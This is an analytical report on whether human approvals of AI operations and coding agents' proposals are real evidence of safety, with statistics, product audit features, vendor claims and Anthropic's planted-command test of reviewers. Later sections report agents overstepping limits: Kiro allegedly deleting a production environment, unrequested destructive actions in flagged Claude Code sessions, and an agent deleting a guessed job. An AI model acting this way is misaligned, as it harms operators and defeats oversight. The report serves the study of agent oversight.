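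A short run of approvals is weak evidence even about *bd*. If each proposal has a chance *bd* of being denied, the chance of *n* approvals in a row is (1 − *bd*)^*n*. The highest value of *bd* that is still compatible with such a run at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit for *bd* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm researchers are looking for. The table applies it to approvals. The last two columns divide the limit by *d* to show how many of the proposals could be faulty.

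| Approvals without a denial | Upper limit for *bd* | Limit for *b* if *d* = 1 | Limit for *b* if *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 3.3% |

If a response plan produces three proposals a week, Microsoft's observation period of two to four weeks yields 6 to 12 proposals. Even if reviewers approve all 12, their long-run denial rate could still be more than one in five. If they catch only 30% of faulty proposals, almost three-quarters of all proposals could be faulty. At the same pace, the team would need nearly two years to collect 300 proposals.

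The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 12 approvals came from three incidents in which an engineer pressed Approve for four clusters each time, *n* is closer to 3, and the limit rises to 63%. The formula also assumes that the chance of a denial stays the same. If reviewers were careful in the first week and hurried in the fourth, the run mixes approvals made under different conditions.

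Under the advice, the team also chooses patterns because they have no denials, but a pattern can have none by chance. Suppose the team follows 20 patterns with 12 proposals each, and reviewers deny 10% of proposals in every pattern over the long run. The chance that a given pattern has no denials is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so five or six of the 20 will probably have none. The team could avoid this problem by choosing patterns from one month's record and testing them on the next month's.

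Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the researchers never examined the patients' hearts, the trial is weak evidence about heart damage, even with thousands of patients. Similarly, if someone approves 300 proposals without ever opening the evidence, almost any share of those proposals could be faulty.

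### Will the next case be like the last?

Even a long and careful record covers only the version of the agent in use at the time and the systems it worked on. Operations agents change often. On August 27, 2026, AWS began storing as memory what DevOps Agent had learned about a customer's systems, and on September 4 it let the agent learn from corrections to past investigations. These changes may well have improved the agent, but a team that counted approvals in August and stopped requiring them in October, in a product that allows this, would be relying partly on the record of an earlier version.

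The customer's systems change too. Restarting the checkout service may be harmless until a new release takes ten minutes to start instead of one. A few weeks of observation may also miss the rare conditions that matter most. A team that watches the agent in September learns little about how it will behave during the November sales.

A standing rule can also let through actions that people would have refused one by one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that, in its first 100 submissions, participants' own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval at the time of the action. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 10 to 40 points, and only 16 participants in that sample had written policies. These policies did not come from a record of repeated approvals, so the result applies only indirectly to Datadog's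 recommendations.

### Evidence that approvals lack

A team can reply that it doesn't rely on approvals alone, because it also knows whether the repairs worked, chooses actions it can reverse, and removes approval only for narrow patterns. This is a good reply, but each part has limits.

Outcomes are the most useful addition to the record because they don't depend on how carefully someone read the proposal. The team has to decide beforehand what counts as failure and how long to wait before checking. Restarting the leaking checkout service, for example, would pass a check at ten minutes but fail one at 24 hours. A useless repair can also look successful if the fault ends by itself, as when shoppers happen to leave the site at the same time.

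A team can observe outcomes only for actions that ran. Suppose engineers approve 97 of 100 proposals, and 2 of the approved actions make things worse. The outcomes of the 3 denied actions are unknown, but the agent would have carried them out in autonomous mode. The team should therefore assume that up to 5 of the 100 would have made things worse in that mode.

A second review of approved proposals can show both how many proposals were faulty and how many of those the first reviewers caught. If engineers denied 3 of 100 proposals, all for good reason, and a colleague later finds 7 faulty ones among the 97 approved, then 10 of the 100 were faulty and the first reviewers caught 3 of those 10. Reviewing only a random sample of the approvals would take less work but give a rougher estimate.

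Reversibility makes mistakes cheaper. Let *W* be the outage time that the team saves on an average proposal by not waiting for approval, and *H* the harm that one additional faulty action does, also in minutes of outage. Removing approval pays off on average if:

*W* > *bd* × *H*

Suppose *W* is 20 minutes and *bd* is 3%. If a mistaken restart loses 60 minutes, removing approval loses an average of 1.8 minutes per proposal and saves 20. If a mistaken deletion means 100 hours of data recovery, the average loss is 180 minutes per proposal, and the team should keep requiring approval. With only 12 approvals, *bd* could be as high as 22%, but the average loss for the restart would still be about 13 minutes, less than the 20 saved. A small record can therefore be enough to justify removing approval for a restart that does limited damage, but never for the deletion.

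*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo an action. An action such as a rollback can be easy to reverse on one service but not on another.

Narrow patterns make future cases more like past ones. "Restart checkout-api in staging when its memory is nearly full" is a safer basis for a rule than "fix memory problems". But each narrow pattern has fewer cases. If 300 approvals are spread evenly over ten services, the team has 30 for each, and the upper limit for *bd* rises from about 1% to 9.5%. The team can pool approvals across services only if it has reason to think a restart is equally risky on all of them.

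### Which product records would help

To check an agent's record, a team needs all the agent's proposals, including those the team denied, and the outcome of each action. It also needs some measure of how thoroughly the proposals were reviewed. The products differ in which of these their documentation covers.

| Product | Decisions on record | Help with outcomes | Help with review depth |
|---|---|---|---|
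| Azure SRE Agent | Approvals and rejections | Whether the agent mitigated the incident, and when | Timestamps, but no documented field for evidence opened or edits |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Approvals, with the operator's identity | Logs of the agent's steps | Optional text of the button pressed |
| Datadog Bits | Actions taken; probably not denials | A separate check of whether the issue is resolved | None documented |
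| Resolve AI | Approved, rejected, pending and expired proposals | Failed actions and approvals later revoked | Timestamps |
| Edge Delta | Approvals, rejections and overrides in each area | None documented | Overrides, if they include edits |

Azure SRE Agent's logs are probably the best starting point for checking repairs. According to Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the agent records each approval or rejection, the input and output of every tool, and the progress of each incident. A shared identifier connects events from the same request. A team could list every decision under one response plan, find the command that followed each approval, and look for later incidents on the same service. It might also estimate decision time from the gap between the agent's message and the decision, though that gap includes the time before anyone saw the message.

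Microsoft does not explain how the software determines that the agent mitigated an incident. If it only checks whether the incident was closed, a restart that fixes the problem for only three hours may count as a success. The team would have to search for repeat incidents itself.

AWS's records show what the agent did better than they show how well a person checked it. AWS keeps a journal of every reasoning step and action in an investigation, and the agent cannot alter this journal afterwards. Since October 9, customers have been able to request a quality review of a completed investigation, which gives an overall verdict of helpful or not helpful. The review could reveal a wrong diagnosis behind an approved repair, but it assesses the investigation, so a correct diagnosis followed by a bad repair might still be rated helpful.

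AWS documents no field in the approval record for changes to the proposal or reasons for the decision, so the optional button text may be the only sign there that an operator chose "Approve Broader".

Resolve AI's dashboard has the most complete count of proposals, and customers can filter it by period and action type. A revoked approval is especially informative because it shows that someone changed their mind. However, Resolve AI lists only one supported action type, silencing alerts. A high approval rate would show that engineers often agree to mute a noisy alert, but it would be almost no evidence of whether the agent can repair the service that triggered it.

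## What vendors and customers have published

Published accounts of AWS DevOps Agent describe how fast it finds the cause of a failure, but include very little about what engineers do with its proposals. On November 28, 2026, AWS's page of customer stories listed 42 accounts. Of these, 23 came from organisations that use or have tested the agent themselves, and 19 from AWS partners, many of which run other companies' systems. None gives counts of proposals, approvals, denials or edits, or describes how an engineer checked a proposal before approving it. AWS chose the stories, so they probably show the agent at its best. This paragraph does not cover customers of Microsoft, Datadog or PagerDuty.

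Most of the stories end with a diagnosis. Several date from before August 25, when the agent could not yet change AWS resources. A few come closer to a repair.

Nine Amazon Ads teams were using DevOps Agent in production in spring 2026. Amazon Ads has also begun experimenting with other agents that take DevOps Agent's analyses and mitigation plans and "propose and ship fixes autonomously". The account doesn't specify whether a person approves each fix before it ships, or how many fixes have shipped. DevOps Agent's own approval rule might not apply, because a different agent makes the change.

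Applied Data Finance, an American consumer lender, uses the agent in disaster-recovery rehearsals. The agent checks conditions before each rehearsal and makes decisions during it. Several engineers used to watch the process together, and now one starts it with a single click. The lender reports that a rehearsal takes 1 hour 42 minutes instead of 2 hours 30 minutes, but doesn't say which decisions the agent makes or whether the engineer can overrule them.

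At Deriv, an online broker, the agent reviews people's work instead. It checks every pull request and returns a verdict of safe, caution or block. Deriv says the agent caught a memory leak and a missing database permission, but doesn't report how often engineers disagree with its verdicts. LG CNS, a Korean IT company, writes that "occasional human validation was still needed" in its evaluation. Of the 42 accounts, this comes closest to describing review depth, but LG CNS gives no figure either.

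### Where AWS's 75% and 94% come from

When AWS made DevOps Agent generally available in March 2026, it wrote that preview customers and partners had reported up to 75% lower mean time to resolution (the average time from the start of an incident to its end), 80% faster investigations and 94% root-cause accuracy. AWS repeated the figures in a post on its developer blog, and InfoQ (2026) called them "compelling". Neither AWS post states how many customers or incidents the figures cover, or who judged whether a diagnosis was right.

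Buyers can infer little about the average result from AWS's "up to 75%", because one favourable case would be enough to support it. Western Governors University's 77% reduction, for example, is based on a single incident and an estimate of how long it would otherwise have taken. Xtremax, an AWS partner, reports a reduction of exactly 75%, from 60 minutes to 15, but it used simulated incidents. AWS does not identify either as the source of its figure.

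No organisation on AWS's customer page reports 94% accuracy. The table shows those that give a percentage or a count.

| Organisation | Setting | Investigations | Root-cause accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megazone Cloud | Test | 28 | 66–72% |
| CloudThat | Several AWS services | 50 | 84% |
| Rapyder | Evaluation | 50 | 92% |
| ServerWorks | Five test scenarios | 5 | 100% |
| Axrail | Production errors in one AWS service | 5 | 100% |
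| Classmethod | Forecast | 200 | 89% expected |
| Xtremax | Simulated incidents | Not given | Over 80% |
| Audible | Live operations | Not given | 84% |
| NCS Australia | Incident response for clients | Not given | 100% |

The first five organisations report 138 investigations in total, and the agent found the cause in about 117 (85%). This is a rough average, because each organisation chose its own incidents and its own standard for a correct answer. The perfect scores are weak evidence, because five successes out of five are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 55%, by the same reasoning applied earlier to runs of approvals. Classmethod writes that it "expects" 89% across 200 investigations, so its figure appears to be a projection.

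AWS has given one figure of its own along with the number of incidents it covers. In a conference talk in December 2025, two AWS speakers said that the agent had found the root cause in 86% of more than 1,000 internal AWS incidents, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up on the developer site DEV Community. At 86%, an approver would see about one wrong diagnosis in seven, compared with about one in 17 at 94%.

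One of AWS's examples shows how uncertain judgements of accuracy can be. In its launch post, AWS attributed Zenchef's fault to misconfigured access rights. On its developer blog and customer page, it now attributes the fault to a code change that could not handle an unfamiliar value in the database. The other details match, including the company hackathon and the 20-to-30-minute investigation. AWS does not explain the difference in either place. It may have made an editing mistake, or someone may have revised the diagnosis later. If the diagnosis changed, an engineer who had approved a change to the access rights based on the first one would have repaired the wrong thing.

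### What the shorter times leave out

Customers often treat investigation time and resolution time as the same. NCS Australia, for example, reports a 73% reduction in mean time to resolution but supports it with a fall in investigation time from 25 minutes to 5, an 80% reduction. It then writes that the agent identified problems in 14 to 18 minutes.

Amazon Ads keeps the two apart. Its investigation time fell by 58% and its mean time to resolution by 33%. If everything outside the investigation took as long as before, and *s* is the share of the original time that went into investigating, then:

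0.58 × *s* = 0.33, so *s* ≈ 0.57

In an incident that used to take 100 minutes, engineers would have spent 57 minutes investigating and 43 on other work, such as choosing a repair, getting approval, applying the change and checking the result. With the agent, the investigation takes 24 minutes and the other work still takes 43, so the other work grows from 43% of the incident to 64%.

The estimate is rough because the two averages may cover different tickets, but it suggests why pressure to remove approvals might grow as investigations get faster. A ten-minute wait for an approver takes up a tenth of a 100-minute incident but about a seventh of a 67-minute one.

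### Why none of these measures is an approval rate

An approval rate is the share of an agent's proposals that people approve, which AWS's figures don't measure. Suppose two teams each have 100 incidents, and for each team the agent correctly identifies the cause of 94 and proposes a restart for all 100. Engineers in the first team approve every restart, including the six based on a wrong diagnosis. Engineers in the second team deny those six, as well as 30 others for which a rollback would be better. The agent's accuracy is 94% in both teams, but its approval rate is 100% in the first and 64% in the second.

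A team that lets its agent restart services without approval can shorten its resolution time, because the agent doesn't wait for a person to approve each restart, but the team then has no approval rate for those restarts.

Amazon Ads also reports that 86% of tickets received an automated root-cause analysis. The 86% from the AWS talk is instead the share of analyses that were correct. If an agent analysed 86 of 100 tickets and got 86% of those right, it would have found the cause of about 74.

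The preview figures also predate the agent's first changes to AWS resources, so they cannot include approvals of such changes.

AWS also advised new customers to track resolution time, time saved on investigations, and accuracy, but did not mention approvals or denials. As a first step, it suggested having the agent investigate an incident from the past 30 days and comparing its answer with the team's. Because the team already knows the answer and has no live repair to decide on, the test doesn't show how its engineers would respond to a proposal.

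*From Toil to Trust* (siddhigupta, 2026), a Microsoft post from March 2026, advises prospective users of Azure SRE Agent to choose between recommendations and automated repairs and to define an approval model beforehand. It promises a shorter mean time to resolution but gives no figure and names no customer.

### Supervision at Delta

Delta Air Lines has described its policy on supervising AI agents in more detail than most of the customers above. MarketBeat reported that Delta's chief architect, Brittany Doncaster, said at AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026 that the airline's agents currently operate with human supervision. Delta also built a "kill switch" into the gateway that carries traffic to its agents, which can cut an agent off within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold.

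Delta's switch has two stages, according to HeadTopics' *AWS 재인벤트 2026, 델타항공과 콕스 오토모티브 AI 안전 시스템 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of another outlet's report. Delta's system sends a warning when the score falls below a first limit, and the switch blocks the agent at a lower limit. Delta can apply the switch to one agent or to all of them. Every action carries the identity of the person who requested the work, and staff can replay what an agent did.

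Doncaster was talking about agents in general. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, describes agents that rebook passengers after a cancelled flight, and neither MarketBeat nor HeadTopics mentions agents that repair Delta's computer systems. "Human supervision" could mean that an employee approves every rebooking, or that someone watches the scores on a screen. Neither outlet reports how many actions were approved or rejected, or how often the switch has stopped an agent.

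A kill switch also acts later than an approval gate. It depends on scores that fall only after an agent has started to perform badly, so it can limit further bad actions but can't stop the first one, as an approver can. Stopping after a few mistakes may be good enough for an agent that makes thousands of small bookings, but it would be less useful for an operations agent whose first mistake takes down the checkout page.

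### Surveys and practitioners' advice

Surveys about AI agents can give an impression of oversight without measuring it. AWS cites a July 2026 IDC survey in which 95% of enterprises ran at least one workflow with an AI agent in production. A company could be in that 95% because an agent sorts its support emails, whether or not anyone reads the results. The Omdia survey mentioned earlier measured only attitudes, and neither survey shows how often a person checks an agent's decision before it takes effect.

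Sandro and Tobi, who write a newsletter for AWS users, tried DevOps Agent and called it a good investigator but no replacement for someone who understands the system. After their third test, they warned readers not to follow its recommendations blindly. Their advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how many engineers follow it.

### How people answer a coding agent's prompts

The closest measurements of approval behaviour come from Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs many commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or users.

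If the two figures are comparable, the denial rate fell from 7% to 3%. Claude may have become better at choosing commands, or users may have become less careful. The mix of users may also have changed, because auto mode, in which software checks the commands instead, was available in the meantime.

The same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval before starting work. A plan comes once, at a natural pause, and covers the whole task, while a permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of a single command. This suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, which would favour asking an engineer to approve a repair plan instead of each operation in it. But users may also reject plans more often because plans contain more to dislike. They may turn down a plan only because they want a different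 approach, whereas they often deny a command because they consider it unsafe or unnecessary.

A high approval rate could be harmless if people caught the dangerous commands. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's decision. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The table is calculated from the totals Anthropic reports.

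| | Tester denied it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

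In the experiment, the previous section's *d*, the share of faulty proposals that reviewers catch, was 0.136. Real users, who approve 97% of prompts, must deny many harmless commands, or catch more of the dangerous ones in their own projects than the testers did in a project that wasn't theirs. If they caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands and denied nothing else, their 3% denial rate would mean that 0.03 / 0.136, or about 22%, of all prompts were dangerous. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic writes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

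Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. A company that counted only the remaining prompts would miss users' decisions to turn the others off.

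Gusto, a payroll software company, says it adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode has blocked at least one command in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Gusto's account does not give the number of prompts its engineers approved or denied before the change.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, most of which it published while replacing manual prompts with its own automatic check as the default. It was more cautious about that check in the earlier post, where it reported that auto mode missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It also called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The 13.6% therefore reflects how the testers clicked through prompts, and a careful reviewer might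 do much better. In August Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Would on-call engineers do better?

An engineer who approves repairs during an outage has some reasons to be more careful than these testers. The testers had nothing to lose, but an engineer's mistake can take a real shop offline, often with the engineer's name in the log. A coding agent may also ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, while an operations agent may make only a few proposals per incident, in which case the 17% from early in the sessions is a better guide than the 5% from late in them. Azure SRE Agent also lets only administrators give approval, and they may know the systems well.

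Other differences suggest the opposite. The testers were not woken at 3 a.m. and had no customers waiting. An engineer who uses AWS's agent has asked for the change and may already be convinced it is right.

A tester who read the planted commands could also easily see that they were dangerous. A mistaken repair, such as the restart of the inventory service in the earlier example, often looks normal, so an engineer could read the whole proposal and still miss the mistake.

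The two kinds of test would therefore measure different skills. To estimate *d* for an operations agent, a company would need to plant proposals based on a wrong diagnosis. Anthropic's results justify running such a test before treating approval as a safeguard, but they cannot show how the test would turn out.

### The disputed Kiro interruption

The best-known production failure in this area involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, reportedly stopped working for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China. According to the allegation summarised in AI Incident Database's *Kiro*, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the Financial Times broke the story, citing four unnamed people.

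Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* noted that Amazon also objected to calling the event an outage.

| Point | Reported allegation | Amazon's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated part of the environment | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool |
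| Extent | About 13 hours | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries; no duration given |
| Other incidents | At least one more | "Entirely false" |

The two explanations of the cause can both be true. An overly broad role allows an agent to delete an environment, but the agent, or the engineer directing it, still has to choose to do so. Amazon's statement explains why nothing blocked the deletion, if there was one, but neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything.

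It is harder to establish whether anyone approved the change. An AWS spokesperson said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. Users can configure which actions it may take. If the allegation is correct, either the approval gate failed to stop the harmful deletion because someone approved it, or there was no gate because someone had earlier allowed Kiro to proceed without asking. Amazon's statement does not establish which happened or describe what an approver would have seen, so it is unclear whether a prompt would have revealed the deletion.

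A secondary account archived by the AI Incident Database alleges that AWS normally required a second engineer to approve a production change, but that Kiro's actions did not trigger this requirement. Amazon's statement lends some support to this. It lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards Amazon added afterwards, which suggests that at least some production access was previously possible without review. It does not show that Amazon had exempted Kiro in particular.

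The same account describes a second incident, in which engineers let Amazon Q Developer resolve a production problem without human intervention. This incident would be more relevant here than the Kiro case, because the AI was reportedly repairing a failure. But Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS, and the account has too little detail to check whether it did.

The story affected how some engineers received AWS's operations agent. When DevOps Agent became generally available, many developers in a Reddit thread questioned its lack of an accountability model, according to InfoQ. One asked whether it was the same agent that had "dropped a production environment last month". The developer probably meant Kiro. Kiro is a separate product, but AWS's repair pipeline also uses it and approves its tools in advance.

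### Harmful actions that people approved

Anthropic's data contains clearer evidence of harm despite approval. In May and June 2026, the company examined Claude Code sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model assessed how severe the harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

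These are shares of flagged sessions, so harm was presumably much rarer across all sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it examined. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the comparison cannot prove that auto mode caused the lower rate. The results do indicate that severe, unrequested actions occurred in sessions where people were supposed to approve what the agent did.

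Anthropic also keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went too far, including attempts to restructure a production database. In another example, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) and from deleting training jobs that used hundreds of graphics processors.

In an example adapted from that log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is designed to block such a deletion because the user never named that job. A user asked to approve the deletion would have seen a valid command of the kind they had just requested, and would have had to look up the job's owner to find the mistake.
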